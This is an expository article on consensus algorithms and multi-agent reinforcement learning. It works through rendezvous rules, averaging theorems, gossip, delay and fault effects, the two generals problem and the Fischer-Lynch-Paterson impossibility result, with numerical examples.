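# Consensus theory and coordination learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning

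## What it means for agents to agree, and what reinforcement learning agents learn

A consensus algorithm is a rule that brings separate agents on a network to hold the same value. The agents may be robots, sensors or servers in a data centre, and the value may be a temperature estimate, the next entry in a database or a place to meet. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents to act well together through trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes. For many consensus algorithms, researchers have proved when they work, how much communication they need and how many faulty agents they tolerate. For trained agents, researchers usually report test scores instead of proofs. There are only partial answers so far to whether the theorems apply to trained agents, or whether engineers can make them apply.

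### Meeting at a point nobody has fixed

Suppose several robots must meet, and nobody has chosen the meeting point. Engineers call this the rendezvous problem. One solution is a formula. Write xᵢ for the position of robot i, and call the robots whose positions it can sense or receive its neighbours. Each robot moves with velocity

dxᵢ/dt = −Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ), summed over its neighbours j,

so it heads towards its neighbours, and moves faster the further away they are. Put three robots on a line at positions 0, 3 and 9, each aware of the other two. Their starting velocities are 12, 3 and −15. These add up to zero, so the average position, 4, stays where it is while all three close in on it. The meeting point comes out of the rule and the starting positions.

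The other solution is to train a policy, a function (here a neural network) that maps what a robot observes to what it does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems*, Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann (2018) ran both solutions on 20 simulated robots that steer like wheeled vehicles and control their acceleration. The formula needed an extra controller with hand-tuned settings to work on these robots, but it eventually brought the average distance between them to zero. The trained policies brought the robots together faster but left a small error.

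*Multi-agent rendezvous in fluid flows via reinforcement learning* (Li, Qiu and Zhao, 2026) compares a written rule with learned policies for simulated swimmers that move at a fixed speed and can only steer. The rule is to turn as hard as possible towards the centre of the swarm. Pairs following it always met in still water and among vortices no faster than the swimmers. In stronger vortices they sometimes failed to meet, because the two partners could end up circling in separate vortices. In vortices up to four times as fast as the swimmers, the best policy from five training runs raised the share of successful meetings by 59% relative to the rule. Under this policy, a swimmer in certain positions does not turn towards a distant partner, and so escapes its own vortex.

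Li and colleagues then fitted a piecewise polynomial to the policy's choices, and that formula also beat the original rule. The polynomial is a written rule but, like the learned policy, has no proof, so dividing rules into written and learned is not quite right.

### Agreement, termination and validity

An agent is anything that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, the standard usage followed in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024). The communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others, with a dot for each agent and a line for each working link. The graph can change as agents move. In one version of the 20-robot experiment, two robots were linked only while they were within 40 units of each other. Trained agents depend on links as much as designed ones do. *Learning of Coordination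 Policies for Robotic Swarms* (2017) describes a rendezvous policy trained with ten robots and tested with up to 100. The policy beat a standard designed rule when the robots could communicate, but did poorly in almost every setting when they could not.

Consensus, or agreement, means that all non-faulty agents end with the same value, or with values within a stated distance of each other. The swimmers have to satisfy the looser version, in which every pair must come closer than a set distance. Computer scientists also require termination, meaning that every non-faulty agent eventually decides.

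Consensus also requires validity, which ties the decision to the proposals. Without it, as *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) points out, agents could satisfy agreement and termination by always deciding on some default value, whatever anyone had proposed. In a common form of validity, given in *Distributed Security* (2026), if all the honest participants propose the same value, they must decide on it. For robots, the rule "everybody drive to the north-east corner" guarantees agreement and termination but may be useless. A sensible validity condition for a meeting point is that it lie within the area spanned by the robots' starting positions, which the averaging formula satisfies. The swimmers' training includes no such condition. It rewards each swimmer for reducing its total distance to the others, wherever that leads. When a designer leaves a desired property out of the reward, agents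 have no incentive to learn it.

### When agents should do different things

Coordination is a different goal from consensus. The agents' actions must fit together so that the group does well, which sometimes requires agents to take different actions.

Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment. In the version of this game in *NETS 412*, a set of lecture notes on game theory (Roth, 2017), a driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go, each gets −100. Neither driver gains anything if both stop, and they crash if both go, so the good outcomes have one car stop and the other go. If the drivers choose independently and neither has a fixed role, the stable solution is for each to stop with probability 100/101. Each driver then earns an average of zero, and they still crash about once in 10,000 encounters.

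A traffic light fixes this. If it favours each road half the time, each driver gets an average payoff of 0.5 and nobody crashes. The drivers agree on the signal, which assigns them different actions. It is probably most useful to think of consensus within coordination as agreement on something, such as a signal, an order of priority or an estimate of the world, from which agents derive different actions. Agreeing on the wrong thing, such as the action itself, does not help.

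*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the crossing example further. In its XOR game, two agents each choose between two actions and earn a reward of 1 only if their choices differ. Researchers often train one policy and give every agent a copy, since this saves data and computing. If both copies independently choose the first action with probability α, their choices differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most one half however long the policy is trained.

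### How reinforcement learning agents learn

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a loop. An agent observes all or part of the world's state and takes an action, such as turning left. For the swimmers, the state is everyone's position and heading and the flow of the water. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer defines. Each swimmer's reward at each step is how much its total distance to the others has fallen since the previous step. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. Over many episodes, the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards.

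Many algorithms train a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from state s. This estimate is written V(s). After each step, the algorithm compares V(s) with a new estimate, r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. In the update described in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm moves V(s) slightly towards the new estimate. If the new estimate was higher than the old one, the algorithm also makes the actor more likely to repeat the action.

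With several agents, the outcome of each step depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a central controller for three robots with six actions each would have to choose among 216 combinations at every step. Letting each robot choose among its own six actions is easier, but the robots' choices then have to be compatible.

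The usual compromise is to train with shared information and act on local information. During training, often in a simulator, the critic can use the full state and every agent's observations. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each agent's actor uses only that agent's observations. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls such methods the most common. Amato covers the cooperative setting, in which all agents receive one shared reward.

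Finding the best joint policy for a team whose members have only local views takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, according to Amato, whereas the time needed for a single agent that observes the full state grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In practice, people who train such teams settle for a good joint policy, normally without knowing how much better the best one would be.

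Agents trained together also learn conventions that other agents may not share. One pair of simulated cars may learn that the northbound car goes first, while another pair learns that it waits. Each pair scores perfectly on its own, but if the northbound car from the first pair meets the other car from the second, both go and they crash. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes the general problem that agents that break ties by an arbitrary convention during joint training may do worse with separately trained partners than with their own.

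### Where consensus theory could enter

Consensus theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning developed largely separately. In distributed computing, Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic processors cannot always break a symmetry between them, and Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in 1985 that even a single crash can prevent deterministic agreement when message delays have no bound. Control engineers came to the subject through work on moving vehicles, including a paper on multi-agent rendezvous that Lin, Morse and Anderson presented in 2003. Reinforcement learning has its roots in psychologists' studies of trial and error, and its multi-agent branch began to grow rapidly only in the mid-2010s, when researchers started using deep neural networks. The older theory could connect to the newer practice in three places, and results about one do not automatically apply to the others.

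Agreement can occur inside the training algorithm. Cheruiyot and colleagues describe training without a central server, in which agents pass the parameters of their neural networks to neighbours over a communication graph. If each agent averages the parameters it receives with its own, consensus theory applies to that averaging step. The agents then come to agree on internal quantities, such as their critics' estimates of future reward, but not necessarily on their actions.

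A protocol can also run inside or around the trained policy when it acts. An engineer could have trained networks make proposals and a fixed rule combine them, or discard extreme messages before they reach a network. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) builds a small protocol into the policy. At every step each agent broadcasts a random number, and these numbers determine the agents' ranking. Each agent's network then ignores information about agents ranked below it, so identical networks receive different inputs and can take different roles. The random numbers coordinate the agents as a traffic light would, but the agents generate the signal themselves. In the XOR game this method succeeded every time when trained and tested on the same game, while deterministic methods succeeded about half the time.

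Finally, theory can prove limits that apply to any policy, however it was obtained. Angluin's result is an example. If agents run the same deterministic policy and receive the same observations, they act the same, whatever their reward function or amount of training. Such limits are easy to overstate because, like positive theorems, they depend on their assumptions. Amato notes that a cooperative problem always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, provided each agent may have its own policy. Fu and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions and one has to wait. A single shared policy scored −0.64. With separate policies, or with one shared policy that also received each agent's identity number, the agents reached the optimum of −0.48. The limit applies to identical agents without identifiers, and numbering the agents avoids it,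 at least where someone can assign the numbers.

### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee has a rule, assumptions and a result. For the rendezvous formula, the rule is the equation for the velocity. In the simplest case, the assumptions are that each robot can immediately move in the direction the equation gives, and that a fixed network of two-way links connects the whole group. The result is that the distances between robots shrink towards zero from every starting position. Establishing this requires a proof, because tests can cover only some starting positions.

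The guarantee holds only under its assumptions. Hüttenrauch and colleagues criticize designed methods for often relying on unrealistic assumptions, such as a connected graph. Their own robots could not make the sideways movements the equation might demand. The swimmers' written rule has the same weakness, although the evidence that it works in slow water comes from simulation rather than a theorem. The rule stops being reliable once the current is faster than the swimmers.

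A trained network can perform as well as a rule that has a guarantee and still lack one itself. The proof for the rendezvous formula relies on the fact that no robot ever moves outside the region the group already spans, so the group cannot spread out. An ordinary network is not known to have this property unless someone builds it in or proves afterwards that it holds. Tests only sample the network's behaviour. If a policy succeeds in all of 1,000 independent random trials, the trials show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for conditions drawn in the same way.

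Adding an agent changes those conditions. Patil and colleagues' method performed perfectly in the XOR game with two agents and with three when they trained it on each. A version trained with two agents and three available actions failed when a third agent joined. Yet on simulated movement tasks, the same design, trained with four agents, worked for teams of two to eight. The researchers had to test the method to learn whether it would transfer. Li and colleagues had a milder problem. Their policies transferred better to smaller swarms than to larger ones, and they remark that such transfer is "usually not guaranteed" in reinforcement learning.

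The evidence on whether consensus theory helps learned coordination therefore comes in several kinds, which cannot substitute for one another. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, but it cannot establish that a real system meets those assumptions. Simulations let researchers run a consensus rule and a learned policy thousands of times under identical conditions and inject faults at will, but only in a simplified world. Li and colleagues' swimmers, for instance, are points that never collide and always know where the others are. Experiments with language-model agents, which exchange written messages, can show whether general-purpose networks reach agreement without being trained on that task, though a different model or different instructions may change the outcome. Tests on physical robots and running computer systems include delays, lost messages and broken parts that a simulation's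 designers did not anticipate. These tests usually offer fewer trials, and it is harder to tell which part caused a failure.

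## Theorems on agreement by repeated averaging

The rendezvous formula is one of a family of averaging rules in which each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. The statistician Morris DeGroot studied such a rule for a panel of experts in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each expert gives every panel member, including themselves, a weight, and the weights add up to one. All the experts then replace their opinions with their weighted averages, and repeat. DeGroot gave conditions on the weights under which the opinions converge. Control engineers later applied the rule to sensors and vehicles, where an agent can only give weight to agents whose values it can receive. Their theorems cover which networks lead to agreement, how fast, and on what value.

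### Three agents in a line

Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, write the rule for agents that exchange messages in rounds as

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)), summed over the neighbours j of agent i.

Here k counts the rounds, aᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j, and the step size ε sets how far an agent moves in one round. As the rounds get shorter, the rule approaches the velocity formula for rendezvous. A value can also be a list of numbers, such as a position or the parameters of a neural network, because agents can average each number separately.

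Suppose three agents are arranged in a line, where the middle agent exchanges messages with both ends but the ends do not communicate with each other. Every weight is 1, the step size is 1/3, and the agents start at 0, 3 and 12. In one step, agent 1 moves a third of the way towards 3, to 1. Agent 2 adds a third of the sum (0 − 3) + (12 − 3), which takes it to 5. Agent 3 moves a third of the way towards 3, to 9.

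| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Largest distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 5 | 7.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3.22 | 5 | 6.78 | 1.78 |

The agents approach 5, the average of their starting values. From round 1 onwards, the error shrinks to two thirds of its previous size each round, and after 16 rounds every agent is within 0.01 of the average.

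The agents never reach exact agreement, and the rule has no step where an agent decides. Repeated averaging therefore provides agreement within a stated distance, but not termination. An agent could work out when to stop if it knew the network and the size of the initial disagreement, but watching its neighbours is not enough. For example, if the left half of a long line of agents starts at 0 and the right half at 10, the agent at the left end sees perfect agreement in the first round.

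### Where the two thirds comes from

The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes the network. Each diagonal entry is the number of neighbours an agent has, or their total weight if the weights differ. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight between two agents, or zero if they have no link. For the line of three it is

```
      1  −1   0
L =  −1   2  −1
      0  −1   1
```

If x is the vector of all the values, the rule for rounds is x(k+1) = (I − εL) x(k), where I is the identity matrix, and the continuous rule is dx/dt = −Lx.

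Some patterns of values keep their shape when L multiplies them and only change in size. These are the eigenvectors of L, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. The line has three:

- (1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0
- (−1, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 1
- (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 3

One round with step size ε multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ελ. At a step size of 1/3, the factors for the three patterns are 1, 2/3 and 0. The starting values 0, 3 and 12 are 5 times the first pattern, plus 6 times the second, plus the third. The first round removes the third pattern. The agreement at 5 does not change, and the remaining disagreement is multiplied by 2/3 every round.

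The same calculation works for any network whose links have equal weight in both directions. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, called the algebraic connectivity, sets how fast the most persistent disagreement dies out. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, linked it to the speed of agreement. After k rounds, the error is at most (1 − ελ₂)ᵏ times its initial size, as long as ε is at most 2/(λ₂ + λₙ), where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue. In continuous time, the error at time t is at most e^(−λ₂t) times its initial size.

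Larger steps help only up to a point. With a step size of 1, the line's third pattern is multiplied by −2 each round, and the middle agent goes from 3 to 9, then −3, then 21. A step size below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has (1/2 here) is always safe, and it ensures that every agent keeps some weight on its own value. Without that weight, two agents that start at 0 and 10 can swap values forever.

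Connection matters because λ₂ is above zero exactly when a path of links joins every pair of agents. The same point follows from half the sum of the squared differences across all links. The continuous rule always moves the agents in the direction that reduces this quantity fastest. In the example, it falls from 45 to 16 to about 7 over the first two rounds. It reaches zero only when every linked pair agrees, which in a connected network means that all agents agree. If the link between agents 2 and 3 fails permanently, agents 1 and 2 settle at 1.5 while agent 3 stays at 12.

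The example makes several assumptions about communication:

- **Who hears whom:** the links connect the whole group, and both ends of a link hear each other.
- **How often:** every link works in every round, and all agents update together.
- **How precisely:** agents send and store exact numbers.
- **With what delay:** messages arrive before the next update.
- **Who takes part:** every agent follows the rule.

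Most of the later theorems relax one or two of these, usually at some cost in speed or in control over the final value.

### Whose starting values count

As in the rendezvous example, the average stays constant when linked agents give each other equal weight, because whatever agent 1 gains from its link with agent 2, agent 2 loses. The average also stays constant under the weaker condition that the weights are balanced, meaning that the total weight each agent gives to others equals the total weight it receives from them. In DeGroot's model, the weights each agent gives, including the one on itself, add up to one. If the weights each agent receives also add up to one, the weight matrix is doubly stochastic, and repeated averaging preserves the average.

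Updating each agent to the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values can seem natural but fail this test. On the line, starting values of 0, 3 and 12 become 1.5, 5 and 7.5 after one step, and eventually settle at about 4.71 instead of their original average of 5. The middle agent has more neighbours, so its starting value gets a weight of 3/7 in the result, against 2/7 for each of the others.

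One-way links can shift influence much further. Ren, Beard and Atkins (2007), in *Information Consensus in Multivehicle Cooperative Control*, work out the limits for three small networks of vehicles. In each network, vehicle 1 receives information from vehicle 2 with weight 1, and vehicle 2 receives information from vehicle 3 with weight 1.5. The networks differ only in what vehicle 3 receives. The last column shows the results of their formulas for the starting values 0, 3 and 12.

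| What vehicle 3 hears | Final value | From 0, 3 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | x₃ | 12 |
| Vehicle 2, with weight 2 | 0.57x₂ + 0.43x₃ | 6.86 |
| Vehicle 1, with weight 2 | 0.46x₁ + 0.31x₂ + 0.23x₃ | 3.69 |

All three networks reach agreement, although in the first two some vehicles have no influence on the result. A fixed network reaches agreement if and only if it contains a rooted spanning tree, meaning that at least one agent's information can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries. Only the starting values of agents that can reach all others affect the result. In the last network all three vehicles can do so, and those that give more weight to others have less influence because they move away from their own starting values faster.

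Exact averaging requires that every agent can reach every other and that the weights are balanced, which is a stronger condition than having a spanning tree. The average is not always the best target, because a designer may want agents with better sensors to count for more. *A Survey of Consensus Problems in Multi-agent Coordination* (2005), an earlier paper by the same three authors, describes weights that each agent adjusts according to how uncertain its own and its neighbours' information is.

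### Why long lines and rings are slow

For a line of n agents with equal weights, λ₂ is 2(1 − cos(π/n)), which is close to π²/n² when n is large. For a ring it is 2(1 − cos(2π/n)), roughly four times as large. The table shows how many rounds it takes, with a step size of 1/3, to halve the slowest-decaying part of the disagreement.

| Agents | Line | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 5 |
| 100 | 2,107 | 527 |
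| 1,000 | about 211,000 | about 53,000 |

On a line, ten times as many agents need about a hundred times as many rounds. The line is only about ten times as long, but averaging spreads information the way heat spreads along a metal bar, with much of it going back the way it came. If 100 agents instead forwarded every starting value with its owner's name, they could all compute the exact average after 99 rounds, the time a message takes to travel the length of the line. This would require names, memory for 100 values and much longer messages, whereas an averaging agent stores one number and does not need to know how many others there are.

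A few long-distance links speed up agreement a great deal. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated 100 agents starting at the values 1 to 100. In one network, 300 links connected each agent to its six nearest neighbours on a ring. The other, a small-world network, also had 300 links, but random rewiring had replaced some local links with shortcuts. The small-world network reached the average more than 22 times faster. The ring needed 1,000 local links to come close to that speed. Engineers can also keep the same links and choose better weights, but Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe the resulting gain in λ₂ as slight.

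So for averaging on a large network, a theorem that promises convergence is of little practical use without a figure for λ₂.

### Links that come and go

In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues simulated particles that all move at the same speed. Each particle repeatedly adopts the average heading of the particles within a fixed radius, plus some noise. The particles often ended up moving in the same direction, even though their neighbours kept changing as they moved. *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse, 2003) explained this behaviour theoretically for a version without noise.

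Their theorem divides time into consecutive intervals of bounded length and requires only that the links appearing during each interval together connect the whole group. The network need not be connected at any single moment. For example, the line of three can use its left link in odd rounds and its right link in even rounds. If linked agents meet halfway, the values go from 0, 3, 12 to 1.5, 1.5, 12, then 1.5, 6.75, 6.75, then 4.125, 4.125, 6.75, and so on towards 5.

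In the proof, each round multiplies the vector of values by a matrix of weights whose rows each add up to one. If the links that appear during an interval together connect the group, repeatedly applying the product of that interval's matrices would bring everyone to the same value. Since the intervals have bounded length and a finite group has finitely many possible networks, only finitely many such products exist. A 1963 theorem by Jacob Wolfowitz then shows that multiplying these products together in any order also leads to agreement. The agreed value depends on both the starting values and the order in which the links appeared.

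This result does not fully explain Vicsek's simulation, in which the particles' headings determine where they go and hence who their neighbours will be. Jadbabaie and colleagues leave that feedback out and allow any sequence of networks. They point out that nothing guarantees the particles on a particular path will stay linked often enough. A group can drift apart before it agrees, and the theorem then does not apply.

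Moreau, in *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems*, the preprint of a 2005 paper, allowed one-way links and used a different argument. As with the rendezvous formula, no agent leaves the range the group already spans, so it remains to show that the range shrinks. It does if, in every period of some fixed length, the links that appear allow at least one agent's information to reach all the others. Moreau proved that this condition is also necessary for the time to reach agreement to be independent of when the agents start. Wei Ren and Randal Beard, also in 2005, extended the matrix-product method to obtain a similar sufficient condition for one-way links. The range argument does not require linear averaging, so it also covers rules whose weights depend on the values.

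When all links are two-way, the fixed length of time is unnecessary, and the gaps between contacts can grow without limit as long as contact never stops for good. This condition is not enough when links are one-way, and Moreau observed that extra communication can even destroy convergence. In one example, agent A starts at 0 and agent C at 1. Agent B listens to A until it is very close to A, and then A listens to B once. Next B listens to C until it is very close to C, and C listens to B once. The cycle repeats, with B getting closer each time before the other agent listens. A and C never agree, because B has nearly copied each of them by the time they listen to it, so they hardly move. If B stops listening to A, all three converge, because B then stays near C and pulls A toward it.

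Researchers are still weakening these conditions. In *Consensus of Multiagent Systems Under Communication Failure*, Bentaibi, Caravenna and colleagues (2024) study links whose strength varies and may drop to zero. Roughly, they count a link only if its strength over time approaches a limiting pattern that never dies out permanently. They prove consensus if one common agent can be reached from every agent by following counted links.

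None of these weaker conditions gives a useful convergence speed by itself. Olfati-Saber and Murray made a stronger assumption, that the network switches among a finite set of networks that are each balanced and connected. They showed that the group then converges to the exact average, at least as fast as it would on the slowest network in the set.

### Random pairs

Agents may also lack a common clock, and so cannot all update in the same round. Boyd, Ghosh, Prabhakar and Shah analysed a solution in *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (2006). At random times, an agent contacts a random neighbour, and both replace their values with the average of the two. This keeps the sum of all agents' values the same, so the values converge to the exact average of the initial ones.

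The speed again depends on a second eigenvalue, this time of the average effect of one exchange. Suppose each exchange on the line of three is equally likely to use the left or right link. When two agents average their values, the group's total squared error falls by half the squared difference between those values. The squared error starts at 25 + 4 + 49 = 78. A left exchange reduces it to 73.5 and a right exchange to 37.5, so the expected squared error after one exchange is 55.5. On average, each exchange on this line leaves at most three quarters of the squared error, whatever the current values.

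This guarantee means that the agents reach agreement with probability 1 over an unlimited time. A run could still use the left link 20 times in a row and make no progress after the first exchange, but the probability of this is about one in a million.

Gossip also needs both partners to complete the exchange. If agent 1 moves from 0 to 1.5 but its reply gets lost and agent 2 stays at 3, the group's average rises from 5 to 5.5. The agents will still agree, but on the wrong number, and their later messages won't reveal the error.

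### Delay, rounding and noise

The effect of delay depends on what an agent compares. If it compares its neighbours' old values with its own value from the same past moment, it keeps moving for a while after it has closed the gap, and overshoots. Olfati-Saber and Murray proved that in a fixed, connected network with two-way links, agents with a common delay τ reach the average from every starting point if and only if τ is below π/(2λₙ). For the line of three, this limit is about 0.52 time units, where one unit is the time the slowest disagreement takes to shrink by a factor of e.

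Linking many agents through one hub speeds up agreement but makes the network less tolerant of delay, because λₙ grows with the number of links at the most connected agent. The delay limit is about 0.39 for a line of 100 agents, but about 0.016 when 99 of the agents each have a link to one hub.

An agent can avoid this instability by comparing old incoming values with its own current value. Moreau, in *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms*, proved that the agents then still reach agreement under any fixed delay, even if the links are one-way and change over time, provided the links connect the group often enough. Angeli and Bliman, in *Extension of a result by Moreau on stability of leaderless multi-agent systems*, allowed arbitrary bounded delays in the version with rounds. However, the agents generally no longer agree on the exact average of their starting values.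 If the line of three holds its starting values until time zero and then runs with a delay of one unit, it settles at about 4.71. A longer delay gives the middle agent's starting value more weight.

Rounding can prevent agreement. Suppose agents can only store whole numbers and the line has reached 4, 5 and 6. With a step size of 1/3, agent 1 calculates 4.33 and rounds it to 4, and agent 3 calculates 5.67 and rounds it to 6. The three values never change again, although a theorem for exact numbers guarantees convergence to 5. The error is small here, but it can be larger on a long line, where the values can rise by 1 from each agent to the next.

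If noise adds a small random error to each update, the links still pull the agents together. But nothing returns their average to its original value, so it wanders further away over time. The theorem of Jadbabaie and colleagues leaves out the noise in Vicsek's model, so it does not cover this case.

As for the last assumption in the list, a single agent that keeps sending its value but never updates it has the same effect as vehicle 3 in the first row of the table. It can pull the whole group to whatever value it sends.

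### What the theorems leave to the designer

Under their assumptions, these theorems establish whether a known rule brings agents to a common value, but not whether that value is any good. Ren, Beard and Atkins describe vehicles that must arrive somewhere at the same time and average their proposed arrival times. Suppose three vehicles propose the earliest times they can arrive, which are minutes 0, 3 and 12. They agree on minute 5, which is within the range of the proposals, but the third vehicle cannot arrive by then.

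The vehicles should have agreed on the latest proposal. They can do so by repeatedly adopting the largest number they receive, which takes two rounds on the line and gives exactly 12. Moreau notes that his theorem does not cover this maximum rule, because an agent may jump straight to the edge of the range. The rule needs its own analysis, and more importantly, someone has to notice that the task calls for a maximum instead of an average.

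The designer also has to decide what agents do with the value. Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that a small change to the averaging rule lets agents hold a formation. Each agent adds a fixed offset to the differences it responds to, so that it aims for a set distance from its neighbours instead of the same position. If the offsets space the three agents on the line two units apart, they end at 3, 5 and 7. They have agreed on a centre at 5, and each has taken its own place relative to it. The proof of convergence is almost unchanged, but it takes the offsets as given, including which agent stands on the left.

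## Theorems on agreement when agents or messages fail

Suppose agent 3 in the three-agent line stalls, so that it keeps sending its starting value, 12, but never updates it. Agents 1 and 2 start at 0 and 3 and follow the averaging rule with a step size of 1/3, as before.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 8.74 | 9.99 | 12 |
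| 20 | 11.17 | 11.48 | 12 |

After 53 rounds, the two working agents, 1 and 2, are both within 0.01 of 12. They agree, but 12 is far outside their starting range of 0 to 3, so validity fails. They cannot tell from the messages whether agent 3 is broken, lying, or ignoring them for a good reason, such as having a better sensor.

Some theorems about faults set limits for every possible rule, including trained policies, while others are guarantees for one particular rule.

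### Two generals and a messenger

In 1978, Jim Gray described a problem in which two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not risk attacking. B sends a confirmation. When it arrives, A is satisfied, but B does not know that it arrived, so now B will not risk attacking. If A confirms in turn, A does not know whether that confirmation arrived.

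Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no number of confirmations is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose a protocol guaranteed a joint attack after some number of delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the recipient must attack even if it did not arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the same argument removes each earlier message until none are left. But with no messages, B has never heard of the plan. A protocol that rules out a lone attack therefore never leads to any attack, even if every message arrives.

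The underlying obstacle is the lack of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge. Unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge, and neither can reliable messages whose delay has no upper limit.

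Even a small uncertainty about timing is enough to prevent common knowledge. If a message without a timestamp arrives either at once or after one second, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so the agents never reach all the levels. If the delay is always exactly one second, they have common knowledge one second after the message is sent. They can also reach it if they share a clock, the message has a timestamp and the maximum delay is known.

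Agents can still coordinate in several ways despite this result. If they know the maximum message delay, they can act within a short time of each other, which is often good enough. They can also rely on facts they all knew from the start, such as a plan they received before leaving camp.

Randomness also helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the generals exchange messages for R rounds. They must not attack if either of them is against it, and they must attack if both are in favour and every message arrives. In a protocol that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised in the 1990s, one general picks a secret random number from 1 to R and includes it in every message. Each general counts how many levels of "I know that you know" the messages have built up, and attacks if both are in favour and the count has reached the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the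 generals act differently only if one count has reached the secret number and the other has not, which has a probability of at most 1/R.

*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) proves that no protocol with R rounds can guarantee a probability of disagreement below 1/R. The proof uses a chain of possible runs of the protocol, from one in which no message arrives to one in which all do. Any two neighboring runs look the same to one of the generals, who is therefore equally likely to attack in both. Along the chain, the probability of attacking must rise from 0 to 1 in R steps, and no step can be larger than the probability of disagreement. With ten rounds, some pattern of message losses causes disagreement at least 10% of the time. Reducing this to 1% takes 100 rounds.

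That figure is for the worst pattern of losses. Knowing how a channel usually fails can help more than a better protocol. For example, if each message independently has a 50% chance of getting lost, A can send ten copies and attack, and B can attack if any copy arrives. A then attacks alone about once in 1,000 attempts.

### Crashes with a deadline

Now suppose messages are reliable but up to f agents may crash. If the agents work in rounds, so that a missing message reveals a crash, they can agree by flooding, which Aspnes (2020) describes in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*. In every round, each agent sends everyone all the starting values it knows. After f + 1 rounds, each agent picks the smallest value it knows.

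For example, suppose A starts with 0, and B and C start with 1. A crashes in the first round, after its message has reached B but not C. If the agents stopped there, B would pick 0 and C would pick 1. In a second round, B sends the 0 to C, and both pick 0. In general, with f crashes, at least one of f + 1 rounds has no crash, and after that round all surviving agents have the same list.

No deterministic protocol can always finish in f rounds if there are at least f + 2 agents. The proof again uses a chain of possible runs in which each run looks the same as the next to some surviving agent. A change in one agent's starting value stays hidden if that agent crashes before it sends anything. A missing message stays hidden if its recipient crashes in the next round before telling anyone, and so on. If the protocol lasts only f rounds, there are enough crashes to hide every change. The agents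 would then have to make the same decision whatever their starting values, which violates validity.

### Crashes without a deadline

If message delays have no limit, an agent that has heard nothing from another agent cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow. It may wait forever for a message, but if it decides alone, the other agent may still be running and may have decided differently.

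Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol avoids this dilemma, even if at most one agent can crash and every message eventually arrives. Suppose the agents must choose 0 or 1, and call a situation open if either decision is still possible. The proof has two steps.

1. **Some starting situation is open.** If none were, the starting values alone would settle the decision. Take starting values that lead to 0 and change them, one agent at a time, into values that lead to 1. At some point, a change to a single agent must flip the decision. But if that agent stays silent from the beginning, the others cannot notice the change, so they decide the same way in both cases.
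2. **An open situation can stay open.** Take the message that has waited longest. Suppose that delivering it always settled the decision, whatever happened first. Then there would be some other event such that delivering the message before it leads to one decision and after it to the opposite decision. If the message and the event concern different agents, their order makes no difference. If they concern the same agent, that agent could fall silent, and the others would have to decide without knowing the order. Either way, the two orders cannot lead to opposite decisions.

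Repeating the second step can produce an unlucky sequence of delays in which every message is delivered but the agents never decide. This can happen even if no agent crashes, because the agents must still allow for a crash.

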